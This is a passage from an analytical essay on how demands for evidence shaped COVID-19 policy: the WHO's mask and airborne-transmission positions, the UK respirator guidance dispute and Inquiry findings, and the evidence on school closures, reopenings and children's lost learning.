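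The demand for proof probably mattered most at the WHO, which took 60 days to reverse its April advice. There was no new trial of masks against COVID-19 in that time, and the WHO relied on kinds of evidence that already existed in April, though in smaller amounts. Supply may have contributed, since the WHO wanted to keep medical masks for health workers, but in June it solved that problem by recommending fabric masks for most of the public, which it could also have done in April.

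The demand for trials was a cause of delay, but not the main one everywhere. In Britain it probably accounted for a few weeks of delay in March and April, alongside the shortage and the lockdown, and for little of the delay after that. At the WHO it may have accounted for most of a two-month delay. The evidence that the demand for trials caused delay is weakest for the United States, because the CDC changed its advice when it learned more about who was spreading the virus, and recommended a kind of mask that no trial had tested among the public.

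## Airborne transmission: which side had to prove its case?

When the WHO recommended masks for the public in June 2020, it still held that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets and close contact. It did not call the virus airborne for another 18 months. Health agencies asked for strong evidence in this dispute, as they had over masks. But this time they already accepted one theory, droplet transmission, and they asked for proof mainly from the people who doubted it.

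### From "NOT airborne" to airborne

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the new coronavirus was airborne. He soon took it back, apologized for using "the military word" and said he had meant spread by droplets. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, connect the remark with the WHO's advice on biological weapons. In that advice, the agency treats an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until firm evidence allows it to relax precautions, whereas in an ordinary outbreak it started from the opposite assumption.

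The WHO then changed its public position in small steps, which the journal Nature collected in a timeline, *Changing views of how COVID spreads*:

- On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and explained that the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air.
- On 9 July 2020 it accepted that it could not rule out infection by aerosols (particles small enough to float) in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, though only at short range.
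- On 20 October 2020 it said that aerosol transmission could occur in places such as restaurants, nightclubs and choir practices. It still described droplets as the main route.
- On 30 April 2021 it said that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, which could stay suspended or travel more than a metre.
- On 23 December 2021 it repeated this advice and added that scientists often called the longer-range kind "airborne transmission".

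The last step changed the advice least, because the WHO had already published a guide to ventilating buildings in March 2021 and described virus floating in the air that April. But the word "airborne" mattered to hospitals. Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) explained that health authorities had long reserved it for a few diseases, including measles, chickenpox and tuberculosis. Hospitals treat these patients in special isolation rooms, and staff wear respirators.

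The WHO then asked a group of advisers, some of whom had criticized it, to revise its terms. Its members came from a wider range of disciplines than such committees usually include. KFF Health News contrasted the group with the CDC's advisory committee, most of whose members study infection control at large hospital systems. According to The New York Times (2024), the revision took more than two years. The group's April 2024 report dropped the five-micron cutoff but did not say which diseases spread in which way. Beggs (2024), in *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*, called the new terms somewhat confusing for that reason.

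### Group 36

*Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023) is an account by the scientists who pressed the WHO to change its position. They report that Lidia Morawska, an air-quality physicist in Australia, had tried since February 2020 to publish a warning about airborne spread, but two leading journals rejected it. On 1 April an editor at one of them explained that the authorities already acknowledged the possibility, although the WHO had publicly denied it four days earlier.

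Morawska drafted a petition to the WHO on 29 March and sent it to colleagues in aerosol physics, virology, medicine, infection control and building engineering. Everyone she asked agreed to sign, and the names they suggested brought the total to 36, so they called themselves Group 36. They wanted the WHO to recommend more ventilation, less recirculated air and fewer people in each room. These requests were mild, and none depended on scarce equipment.

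A WHO official telephoned within an hour of receiving the petition, and the two sides held a conference call on 3 April. The scientists believed afterwards that the WHO's invited experts had tried to undermine them. In its written reply of 16 April, the WHO described the role of airborne transmission as "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to aerosol-generating procedures, which are treatments thought to release fine particles, such as putting a breathing tube down a patient's throat.

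Some members were government employees who could not campaign in the press, so the group rewrote the petition as an open letter to a scientific journal. Two journals rejected it in May and June. A reviewer for the second journal thought that falling case numbers in countries that relied on distancing gave reasonable assurance that the virus spread by contact and perhaps large droplets. That conclusion does not follow, because distancing also reduces infection by aerosols, which are most concentrated close to the person who exhales them.

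A third journal published the letter on 6 July with more than 230 signatures, and newspapers around the world covered it. The next day the WHO acknowledged "evidence emerging" of airborne spread, and two days later it first admitted the possibility in a brief. No decisive experiment had appeared that week. The same scientists had made much the same argument in private for three months, so publicity probably explains the timing better than new data do.

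This account comes from the scientists' side. The WHO letters they quote are good evidence of the WHO's position, but their impression of the mood on the call is weaker evidence. No one can say how many lives an earlier change would have saved, as Morawska and colleagues accept.

### Where the droplet theory came from

Many nineteenth-century doctors had blamed epidemics on bad air. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued against them in *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910). He thought that most infections passed by contact, or through droplets that travelled only a short way. He found no evidence that airborne infection mattered much in most common diseases, and recommended discarding it as a working hypothesis, though he did not claim to have disproved it. He also feared that people who blamed the air would not bother to avoid contact. His judgement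 was reasonable given the instruments of 1910, but later doctors treated it as an established fact.

The five-micron line came from a separate mistake. In the 1930s William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, put the limit for floating particles near 100 microns. Tuberculosis researchers focused on a limit of about five microns, because the disease usually begins deep in the lungs and only particles smaller than that reach so far. Dancer (2026), a microbiologist who belonged to Group 36, explains in the history *Evolution of Understanding of COVID-19 Transmission* that earlier scientists mistook the size that can reach the deep lung for the size that can stay in the air.

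Hospitals based their rules on the five-micron cutoff between droplets and aerosols. Droplet precautions cost much less than airborne precautions and let patients share a bay, so hospitals had a practical reason to keep the list of airborne diseases short.

### What each side had to show

Both sides agreed that people mostly caught COVID-19 from someone nearby. The WHO and the CDC took this as evidence for droplets, but aerosols would produce the same pattern because they are most concentrated near the infected person, as smoke is near a smoker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor thinks droplets are three times as likely as aerosols to be the main route. If a pattern of mostly close-range infection is equally likely under either theory, observing it should leave the odds at three to one. To shift the odds substantially, the doctor needs an observation that one theory predicts much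 better than the other. If an outbreak across a whole room is ten times as likely when aerosols are the main route as when droplets are, one such outbreak shifts the odds to ten to three in favour of aerosols.

The choir practice that Greenhalgh and colleagues had cited in the BMJ in April 2020 was an outbreak of this kind. In May the CDC reported that the singers had had many chances to catch the virus from droplets or shared objects. Members of Group 36 then obtained the seating plan and found cases all over the room, with no cluster around the first patient, which droplets cannot easily explain. Dancer reports that only a handful of singers had used the toilets and that everyone had sanitized their hands on arrival.

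A doctor should still hesitate before applying the ten-to-one figure to the whole epidemic. Investigators choose outbreaks to study because they are large and unusual, so the choir outbreak shows that airborne infection can happen but not how often it does. The evidence from the choir was consistent with the WHO's October 2020 position that aerosols infected people in particular settings. Dancer overstates the case for airborne spread by claiming that superspreading, in which one person infects many, can happen only through the air. Ebola spreads by contact, and many mourners have caught it at a single funeral.

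The agencies did not hold the droplet theory to the same standard. Greenhalgh and colleagues examine an article from the summer of 2020 in which members of the WHO's expert group on infection control said that the evidence did not support significant airborne transmission. For the droplet theory, the article cited one family, one hospital patient whose air samples contained no virus, and one flight on which nobody was infected. In March 2021 a review commissioned by the WHO discounted apparent airborne outbreaks because investigators "cannot rule out that droplet and fomite transmission could also explain" them (fomites are contaminated objects). By that rule, only supporters of the airborne theory had to exclude every alternative. According to Dancer, nobody has ever demonstrated that particles larger than 100 microns infect people with any respiratory virus.

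The proof that sceptics wanted was also hard to obtain. Air samplers damage the virus as they collect it, so a failure to grow it is weak evidence that the air contained no live virus. In 2020 researchers did collect live virus two to almost five metres from patients, and its genetic sequence matched that of a patient in the room. In another experiment, hamsters infected other hamsters through a connection that only particles smaller than ten microns could pass through. In the 1960s doctors had accepted that tuberculosis was airborne on the basis of animal experiments, though nobody has ever grown its bacteria from the air. The hamster experiment did not persuade the WHO's experts in the same way, and in April 2021 the chair of their group still wanted a much higher level of evidence before changing policy.

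In the statements that Greenhalgh and colleagues collected, the WHO's representatives cited trials when they discussed masks, but on transmission they objected to the quality of air sampling and outbreak studies. These statements do not quite support Dancer's claim that the WHO required randomized trials to confirm airborne spread, and nobody could have run a trial of how a virus travels. Ranking trials above other evidence probably made officials quicker to dismiss laboratory and outbreak studies, but putting the burden of proof on the airborne theory did more harm than the demand for trials. If the agencies had held the droplet and airborne theories to the same standard, they would have had to admit that they did not know the main route.

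British officials raised the burden of proof by asking which route was dominant. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which replaced Public Health England in 2021, argued in its closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists had recognised the risk of airborne spread from the beginning but did not know how much it contributed. Officials chose precautions to suit the route they thought dominant. Under that rule, critics had to show that most people caught the disease from the air, not just that some did. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, still considered this uncertain in 2024.

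### Japan's early advice

On 9 March 2020, 19 days before the WHO's denial, the Japanese government told the public where infections had been happening. Its contact tracers had investigated where each patient might have caught the virus, as well as whom they might have infected. The clusters they found all involved a closed space with poor ventilation, a crowd, and people talking within arm's reach of one another. The government asked people to avoid such places, advice it later shortened to the "3Cs". It admitted that it did not know how much this would help, and asked for precautions "even before scientific evidence for clear standards is found".

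This advice made sense whether the virus spread mainly through droplets or aerosols, because keeping out of arm's reach protects against droplets and avoiding stuffy rooms protects against aerosols. The WHO added the 3Cs to its own public advice on 13 October 2020, seven months later.

Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos studied the WHO, the UK and Canada, with Japan as a contrasting case. In March and April 2021 they collected public documents, press articles, official tweets and transcripts, following references until they agreed they had enough detail on each case. They analysed this material using ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who treated science as a contest for prestige in which the leading players also decide what counts as good work. They concluded that hospital infection specialists, most of them committed to evidence-based medicine, had kept aerosol scientists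 off the most influential committees. One member of the WHO's infection committee had dismissed the open letter's signatories as mostly "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies".

Two Canadian cases help separate the effects of doctrine from those of shortage. In June 2020 Quebec's director of public health forbade health workers to wear N95 respirators except for a few designated procedures. The nurses' union said there was no shortage, and the health minister later confirmed this. In March 2021 a labour tribunal sided with the nurses. In British Columbia, officials in one school district ordered classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them. A shortage cannot explain that order, which suggests that the officials believed the air was harmless.

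The study is weaker at explaining why officials thought as they did. All three researchers accepted airborne spread and said so, and Greenhalgh had campaigned for its recognition. They picked disputes that were already prominent in the news, and added Japan because its policy was different. Cases chosen this way could illustrate their theory but hardly test it. A reviewer objected that infection specialists had simply believed their own evidence and were not defending their status. The researchers replied that such beliefs are honest, but that people whose standing depends on a theory are slower to give it up. Published documents would look much the same under either explanation.

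They also overstate the contrast with Japan. They write that Japan accepted airborne transmission from the outset, but also that its early documents made no firm statement about how the virus spread. The second description fits the advice of 9 March better. Japan had far fewer deaths than Western countries but more than Taiwan, and it had strict border controls, long quarantines and a large corps of tuberculosis contact tracers. Its results therefore cannot show how much the 3Cs achieved. Still, the 9 March advice shows that a government could act on the possibility of airborne spread with the evidence available at the time.

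### The respirator decision of December 2020

Britain's hospital rules were stricter at first. The first guidance followed the rules for MERS, and officials then classed COVID-19 among the most dangerous infectious diseases, for which staff wore FFP3 respirators. Officials removed it from that class on 19 March 2020. On 28 March, the day the WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne, a letter from NHS England (2020) and other bodies told staff to wear a fluid-repellent surgical mask within a metre of a COVID-19 patient and to keep FFP3 respirators for areas with aerosol-generating procedures.

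By December a more infectious variant, later called Alpha, was filling hospitals in London and the south-east. The rules for hospital staff came from the IPC Cell, a committee with members from the health services, public health agencies and government departments of all four UK nations. Colin Brown of Public Health England told its meeting of 22 December that scientists' understanding of aerosol transmission had changed. He advised a precautionary move to FFP3 respirators while waiting for evidence, according to minutes quoted in BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*. The cell decided not to change the guidance.

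Public Health England gave its reasons the next day in *The use of FFP3 respirators for all suspected and confirmed COVID-19 patients* (2020), which recommended a precautionary approach "in the absence of evidence" rather than waiting for proof of harm that officials would have to remedy later. Infected patients seemed to carry more virus, so they might also exhale more. Hospitals were reporting larger outbreaks on wards, and clusters among staff who had not worked the same shifts, which suggested that patients had infected them. One hospital had 170 staff off sick with COVID-19 in December, up from 65 in November.

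The paper included evidence against its own proposal. A rapid analysis by NHS England had found no immediate sign that staff were sick more often than infection rates in their communities would predict, and there was no substantive evidence that the variant spread in a different way. Public Health England therefore proposed that staff wear FFP3 respirators only where hospitals could not quickly improve ventilation or take similar steps. Places that could not yet test the fit of FFP3 respirators might use FFP2 ones in the meantime. Officials would review the evidence every week and could return to surgical masks once it showed no extra risk. Vaccination would also soon reduce the danger.

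Few proposals during the pandemic applied the precautionary principle as carefully as this one. It identified a threat, chose a proportionate remedy and included a way to end the measure. In its closing statement, the UKHSA played the proposal down, describing the exchange in the cell as one official giving a personal view in a professional capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the paper written the day after the exchange, which was in the agency's name and headed as its recommendation.

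The cell worked by consensus, and its chair judged whether members had reached one. Such a committee tends to keep its current rule when members disagree, so anyone who wanted a change had to persuade nearly everyone. In February 2021 the Royal College of Nursing and 18 other organizations wrote to the prime minister asking for better ventilation and better masks. Their letter criticized the official evidence review behind the rules, whose eleventh version still found no clear evidence of airborne spread outside the listed procedures. After government science advisers published a paper on the subject, the health department asked the cell for its position again. The cell discussed it on 28 April, according to a document submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, but the rule did not change.

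On 17 January 2022, almost 13 months after Brown's advice, the guidance changed to say that respirators should be available to all relevant staff where a local risk assessment called for them. Susan Hopkins, the UKHSA's chief medical adviser, described the background in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). At a meeting ten days before the change, officials had agreed that the existing guidance was sufficient but could be more "enabling", in response to continuing questions. The new rule came after pressure, the emergence of the Omicron variant and the WHO's change of wording, but without the proof that the cell had seemed to be waiting for. No trial had settled the matter, and an official evidence panel on airborne transmission did not report until July 2022.

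The cell also deleted the word "wholly" from the rule on respirators. The old rule required them around patients whose infection spread "wholly" by the airborne route, so it did not cover a disease that spread partly through the air. After the change, many readers concluded that staff needed respirators for every COVID-19 patient, which the cell had not clearly said.

### The case for surgical masks

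The UKHSA's closing statement defended the decisions by arguing that officials should work from available evidence and not make "unevidenced assumptions about risk". The officials reasoned from related viruses, such as those that cause SARS and MERS, and from early Chinese research that pointed to droplets. This defence is weak, because the droplet theory was also an assumption and the comparison with MERS had initially led Britain to FFP3 respirators.

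Hopkins made a better argument, which was that even if the virus is airborne, respirators might not protect hospital staff much better than surgical masks, because staff wear them imperfectly for long shifts and catch infections elsewhere. FFP3 respirators performed well in laboratories, but she told the Inquiry that every review had found only weak evidence of an advantage on the wards. Whitty called that evidence extremely weak, and one of the Inquiry's infection-control experts agreed that none of it was high quality. The harms were better documented. Staff had suffered facial ulcers, dehydration and difficulty breathing. Respirators also muffle speech and hide expressions, which is hard on patients with dementia or limited English.

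These are good reasons not to put every health worker in a respirator indefinitely. They are less persuasive against Public Health England's proposal, which officials would have reviewed after a week. Weak evidence of an advantage also does not show that there is none. The cell applied its standard inconsistently, since it required FFP3 respirators for aerosol-generating procedures without asking for trials showing that they worked better there. In January 2022, researchers were still seeking funds to compare the two kinds of mask in hospitals.

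Officials also had practical reasons for caution. At the January 2022 meeting, they noted that testing the fit of respirators for so many staff would be difficult even if the evidence came to favour wider use. Hopkins denied that shortages had shaped the guidance. Shortages may have mattered in March 2020, but they explain little by December. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told the Inquiry that the government had stopped ordering more FFP3 respirators in June 2020, according to Pulse's *Evidence weak for doctors using FFP3 over surgical masks, Covid inquiry hears*. The government is unlikely to have done this if it expected its rules to require more, so by then the guidance was probably determining the supply.

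The defence does not cover ventilation. The UKHSA named ventilation and the separation of infected people as the best steps against every respiratory infection, so it is difficult to see why advice to open windows should have waited for agreement about the dominant route of transmission or about masks.

### The Inquiry's verdict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 3 report, on healthcare, on 19 March 2026. Its statement that day, *We coped, but only just* (2026), called the initial infection-control guidance flawed because the guidance assumed spread by contact and failed to consider how far the virus also spread by aerosol. The first of the report's ten recommendations is that future guidance should cover each plausible route of transmission until evidence rules that route out. The Inquiry also wanted the body that writes the guidance to have a broader membership.

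This reverses the burden of proof that Group 36 faced. In the spring of 2020, officials would have had to rule out airborne spread before ignoring it, which they could not have done. A drawback is that the new rule also applies to contaminated surfaces, so hospitals would have to keep up precautions against them until researchers had ruled out that route. The rule also leaves part of the December 2020 dispute open, because the cell could have accepted that the virus was airborne and still doubted that respirators were better than surgical masks.

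Campaigners noticed this gap. The Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), which says it represents 65,000 health workers, said it had been vindicated on the science. But in BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, its chair, Barry Jones, objected that the Inquiry's call for more research on respirators denied staff protection they already had a legal right to. In a final letter to its members, CATA (2026) noted that the report recommended caution without naming the precautionary principle. In June, the Hazards Campaign (2026), a workplace safety group, asked the government to make the protections legally binding, since hospitals can depart from guidance.

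Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had earlier declined to make an interim recommendation on protection in hospitals. She explained in a ruling that the experts did not agree about transmission, still less about FFP3 respirators, and that she had to analyse all the evidence first. An inquiry has good reason to hear all its witnesses before reaching a conclusion, but her ruling meanwhile left the existing hospital rules in force.

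The government published a new pandemic preparedness strategy on 25 March 2026, six days after the report. CATA's vice-chair, Kamini Gadhok, complained that the strategy still treated respirators as a last resort for staff who care for infectious patients at close quarters. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard where the government reports its progress on the recommendations.

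## Schools: precaution on both sides

Officials asked for more evidence on masks and respirators and recommended them late, but most governments closed schools within weeks on evidence that was no better. By 1 April 2020, 185 countries had closed schools in all or part of their territory, affecting 89.4% of the world's children, according to *Infection prevention guidelines and considerations for paediatric risk groups*, an account of Norway's reopening. No one had run a trial of school closure against COVID-19 when these governments acted. The main arguments over proof came later, when governments had to decide whether children could go back.

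### When schools closed and reopened

| Place | Closed | First pupils back | Other pupils back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 16 March 2020 | 15 April 2020, up to fifth grade | From 18 May 2020 |
| Norway | 13 March 2020 | 27 April 2020, years 1 to 4 | 11 May 2020 |
| Sweden | March 2020, upper secondary only | Ages 6 to 15 never left | After the summer holiday |
| England | After lessons on 20 March 2020 | 1 June 2020, some year groups | September 2020 |
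| Los Angeles | 16 March 2020 | 13 April 2021, primary schools | Late April 2021 |

English schools stayed open throughout for vulnerable children and for those whose parents did essential jobs. A second closure began in January 2021 and ended in March, according to the education department's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. *Children in the household and risk of severe COVID-19* describes how Sweden kept attendance compulsory for children aged 6 to 15 and taught older pupils online. In Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, the youngest pupils were out of their classrooms for almost 13 months.

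Norway is a useful test of the claim that demands for evidence slow precautionary action, because its health agency made such a demand and the government kept schools closed anyway. On 23 March, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health proposed that the government consider reopening nurseries, and schools for children up to the age of ten, because it considered the medical evidence for closing them weak. The next day the prime minister, Erna Solberg, extended the closure until after Easter, according to leaked documents described in The Local's *Norway health agency wanted to reopen schools* (2020). The institute and the government's education and family agencies then concluded that the disadvantages of the closure outweighed the advantages, according to the institute's slides, *Reopening schools in Norway*. On 7 April the prime minister announced a gradual reopening.

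### What British advisers knew in March 2020

Most of the relevant research was about influenza. In February, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised SAGE, gave three reasons to expect school closures to be less effective against the new virus than against influenza. The virus took longer to pass from one person to the next, so schools would have to stay shut for longer to have the same effect. It had also spread faster in Wuhan than influenza did in 2009. And in 2009 some adults were already immune, so a larger share of infections happened in schools.

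Nobody knew how often children caught the new virus. On 11 February, officials discussed figures showing that only 1–2% of known cases were children. This could mean that children rarely caught it, in which case closing schools would do little, or that their cases were too mild to be tested, in which case schools might be driving the epidemic. Only antibody tests could settle the question, and there were none yet. This account comes from Whitty's (2025) *Ninth Witness Statement of Professor Sir Christopher Whitty*, written for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

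Russell Viner, a paediatrician who was then president of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, reviewed the research in March and sent an early draft to Whitty. He found little evidence to support closure. He told the Inquiry that the influenza studies suggested closure would work less well against a virus like this one (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *22 October 2025*, 2025).

On 16 March SAGE still regarded school closure as one of the less effective single measures. That day the prime minister asked people to work from home and avoid pubs and theatres, but left schools open. Two days later SAGE advised closing them as soon as practicable. Its members now thought that London could run out of intensive care beds by early April, though they had learned nothing decisive about children since the 16th.

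SPI-M-O estimated that closing schools would cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, by 10% to 20%. It thought the measures announced on 16 March had already brought the number near 1, but did not know whether it was above or below 1, so even a modest cut seemed worth having. If each case was infecting 1.1 people, 100 cases would lead to about 260 in the tenth round of transmission. A 15% cut would lower the reproduction number to 0.935, and the tenth round would have about 50 cases. But if each case was infecting 1.5 people, the same cut would lower the number only to about 1.3, and the epidemic would continue to grow. Viner told the Inquiry that the estimate was very reasonable, and that closure could help as part of a set of measures but would not achieve much alone.

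England closed its schools a week after Norway, and doubts about evidence may have contributed to the delay. Whitty recalls caution about closing schools "based on little data", though nobody in these records asked for a trial. Waiting had a drawback, since SPI-M-O had written on 3 February that closures meant to delay an epidemic would be most useful early. But officials' reasons for waiting were mostly about the harm closures could do. Poorer families depended on free school meals, nurses would have to stay at home with their children, and grandparents might be drawn into childcare just when they most needed to avoid infection.

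Preparing to close schools would have been a much less disruptive precaution than closing them. Whichever fear turned out to be right, children who had to stay at home would have been taught better. Whitty considers that advisers had made the possibility of closure clear to ministers in February. Yet the government did not start planning until the day before the decision, according to evidence reported in BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. The Trades Union Congress (2025), the federation of British unions, told the Inquiry that the government's action plan of 3 March contained a single paragraph on possible closures.

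The Inquiry's report on political decisions, published in November 2025, criticized the decision of 18 March to close schools as comparatively hasty and based on limited evidence that closures would curb infections, according to *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a summary by the campaign group Children's Rights Alliance for England. England did not assess the effect on children's rights, and the Inquiry recommended a law requiring such assessments. It accepted that there might have been no time for one in March, but thought officials should have commissioned one as soon as they could.

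Four months later the same Inquiry faulted hospital guidance for ignoring a route of infection that nobody had ruled out. The two verdicts are compatible, because a government should need more evidence to send millions of children home than to open a window on a ward, which does far less harm. The Inquiry's report on children and young people is due in the first half of 2027 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026).

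### Why precaution gave two answers

The precautionary principle could support either closing schools or opening them, because infection and lost schooling were both serious and uncertain harms. This is an example of Sunstein's objection to the principle.

The harms of infection and school closure fall on different people. COVID-19 was mild in most children, and by mid-2020 Viner had come to think that schools were closed largely to benefit adults. Infections also multiply within days at the start of an epidemic, whereas the damage from closure builds up over weeks. A cautious government could therefore close schools in March and reopen them in April or May without contradicting itself, much as Denmark and Norway did. The choice was harder the following winter, when infections were rising again and children had already lost months of school.

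Much of the case for opening schools came from paediatricians. In June 2020 more than 1,500 members of Viner's college signed an open letter urging the British government to get children back to school. The same month, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that plans for the next school year should start from the goal of having pupils physically present. In October, Snape and Viner (2020) wrote in *COVID-19 in children and young people* that schools seemed to play only a limited part in transmission when they took precautions. They argued that measures affecting children's wellbeing should go ahead only if there was evidence that they helped, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to close schools.

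Teachers' unions put the burden of proof on those who wanted to reopen schools. In May 2020 the National Education Union, the largest teachers' union in England, set five conditions for reopening: much lower case numbers, a national plan for distancing, regular testing, a way to test a whole school when a case appeared, and protection for vulnerable staff. The Los Angeles teachers' union insisted on vaccines for its members and lower county infection rates before schools reopened, and reached an agreement with the district in March 2021.

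The unions were mainly worried about staff and pupils' families, which was reasonable in 2020. *Schooling amidst a pandemic in the United States* notes that many American teachers were at high risk because of their age or health. Whitty accepts that nobody could be sure of the risk to school staff at the start, though it later turned out to be relatively modest. He adds that even if models had shown no benefit from closing schools, it would have been hard to run them normally in the first wave because parents and teachers were worried. In Norway, almost 30,000 people joined a Facebook group called "My child should not be a guinea pig for COVID-19", Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

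The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. In July 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics joined the two main American teachers' unions in a statement that schools in places with a lot of infection should not have to reopen against the judgement of local experts. Many of the unions' demands could also have been met without keeping children at home for a year. Demanding proof did the most harm when nobody specified how much evidence would be enough, or when the evidence could come only from open schools. *Closing schools is not evidence based and harms children*, an article in the *BMJ*, observed that closures had prevented researchers from obtaining some of the evidence about how children spread the virus.

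### Infection in open schools

By the summer of 2020 researchers knew more about whether children caught the virus than about whether they passed it on. Viner and colleagues pooled 32 studies and found that people under 20 had 44% lower odds than adults of being infected by a known case. The difference was clearest in children younger than 10 to 14. The data were too weak to show whether infected children were less likely than adults to infect others.

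When some year groups returned to English schools that June, a survey by Public Health England found almost no infection in them. Viner noted that schools might be safe, or that the lockdown might have left so little virus in circulation that nobody could have caught it anywhere. His work with modellers in Oxford also supported reopening in June, but only if schools were part of a working system for testing people and tracing their contacts.

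The evidence from Norway's reopening had the same limitation. Godøy, Grøtting and Hart (2022), in *Reopening schools in a context of low COVID-19 contagion*, compared changes in infection among returning pupils, their parents and their teachers with changes among similar people who had very little contact with schools. They found no increase across all year groups combined, and a possible small, temporary one among upper secondary teachers. Their design accounts for anything that affected both groups equally, such as warmer weather, but it cannot show what would happen where the virus was common.

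Stage, Shingleton and colleagues (2021), in *Shut and re-open*, studied the growth of confirmed cases or hospital admissions in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the German states. Growth slowed about seven days after schools closed, and bringing back only some year groups made no clear difference. The finding about closure is less secure. Norway, for example, announced school closures on the same day as a ban on large gatherings, border controls and the closure of many businesses, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

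Sweden offers a cleaner comparison because its lower secondary schools stayed open in spring 2020 while upper secondary pupils studied at home. Parents of the oldest lower secondary pupils and the youngest upper secondary pupils lead similar lives, but only the first group had children in classrooms. In *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (2021), the economists Jonas Vlachos, Edvin Hertegård and Helena Svaleryd used national registers to link pupils and teachers to their families. Parents of children in the open schools had 17% higher odds of a positive test (confidence interval 3% to 32%). Teachers in the open schools had about twice the odds of infection of teachers who worked online (odds ratio 2.01, interval 1.52 to 2.67), and the partners of teachers in the open schools had 29% higher odds than the partners of those working online.

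Vlachos and colleagues concluded that keeping lower secondary schools open had only minor consequences for the overall spread of the virus in Sweden, but that teachers might need more protection. As in mask trials, infections can spread from one group to the other and shrink the difference between them. A pupil may infect a parent, for example, who then infects colleagues with children in the closed schools. The true effect on the country was therefore probably somewhat larger than the comparison suggests. Swedish laboratories also tested few people with mild symptoms that spring. The 17% is not comparable with SPI-M-O's estimate of 10–20%, which referred to transmission in the whole population.

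The Swedish finding on teachers can be reconciled with the *BMJ* article, which reported that school staff were no more likely than other workers to go to hospital with COVID-19 or die of it. The Swedish study compared teachers in classrooms with teachers at home, while many of the other workers in the *BMJ* comparison were also going out to work. The article added that confirmed COVID-19 kept similar proportions of primary and secondary teachers off work in England in autumn 2020, although secondary pupils had much higher infection rates. This suggests that many of the absent teachers caught the virus outside the classroom.

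Together, these studies support reopening schools when infection is low, with some protection for staff. They are a much weaker guide to a winter wave with a more infectious variant, like the one England faced in January 2021. Viner's two later reviews strengthened his view that schools made a limited contribution to transmission, but a limited contribution can still matter when hospitals are nearly full, as it did in the March 2020 calculation.

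### What children lost

Researchers could measure lost learning more directly because many schools already tested their pupils every year. Dutch primary pupils sit national tests in the middle and at the end of the school year, and in 2020 these fell shortly before and shortly after an eight-week closure. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), by Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen, compared the progress of about 350,000 pupils between the two tests with progress over the same months in the previous three years. It found a loss of about three percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to a fifth of a school year. The schools had been closed for roughly that long, so pupils had learned little or nothing at home. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had less education.

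The Netherlands had a short closure, fairly equal school funding and very good internet access, so students in other countries probably lost more learning. School disruption worldwide averaged 25 weeks up to March 2021, according to UNESCO figures in *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting*. The World Bank estimated the average loss at 0.17 standard deviations, or about half a year of learning, as cited in *Distress following the COVID-19 Pandemic among Schools’ Stakeholders*.

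Some of the damage lasted. In 2024, American fourth and eighth graders still scored five points lower in reading than in 2019 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main federal test. Both grades had lost two of those points since 2022, when almost all schools were open. In mathematics, eighth graders were eight points below their 2019 level and had not recovered since 2022, while fourth graders had regained part of their loss and were three points below.

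A decline that continues after schools reopen must have other causes as well, and international results also suggest that closures were not the only cause. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, found in 2022 that average scores in its member countries had fallen by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading since 2018. But reading scores were already falling before the pandemic, and the OECD saw no clear difference in trend between countries with short closures and countries with long ones. Sweden's scores fell too, although its 15-year-olds had mostly stayed in class. The Dutch study is better evidence than the national averages of how a closure affects learning, because it follows the same children over the months when schools were closed.

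School closures also harmed children in ways beyond lost learning. More than 300 million children relied on school meals, and teachers are often the first to notice abuse. The Inquiry found that incidents of death or serious harm to children under one in England were 31% higher between April and September 2020 than a year earlier. Because babies do not go to school, this figure is evidence about the lockdown as a whole, though someone might have noticed a family in trouble through an older brother or sister at school.

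By 2021, the evidence that long closures harmed children was stronger than the evidence on how much infection they prevented. In March 2020 officials knew closures would be harmful but not how harmful, and closing schools for a few weeks was a defensible response to the threat to hospitals. A year of closure was much harder to justify, particularly for young children, who were the least likely to catch the virus and had the most trouble learning from a screen.

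### The Norwegian trial that did not happen

Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, led by Atle Fretheim, proposed measuring the effect of school closures by randomizing the reopening. Years 1 to 4 were already due back. For years 5 to 10, a draw, possibly televised, would decide which half of the schools in each municipality reopened immediately and which half reopened four weeks later. The trial's target was 116,750 participants (ISRCTN, 2020).

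The researchers planned to compare the share of positive tests among adults living with the pupils. Infections were so rare in Norway that the researchers would have had almost no chance of seeing a difference in the general population. They would also have followed grandparents' hospital admissions, pupils' wellbeing and test scores, and parents' working hours. They recognized that parents with a child back in class might get tested more often, which was a likely source of bias.

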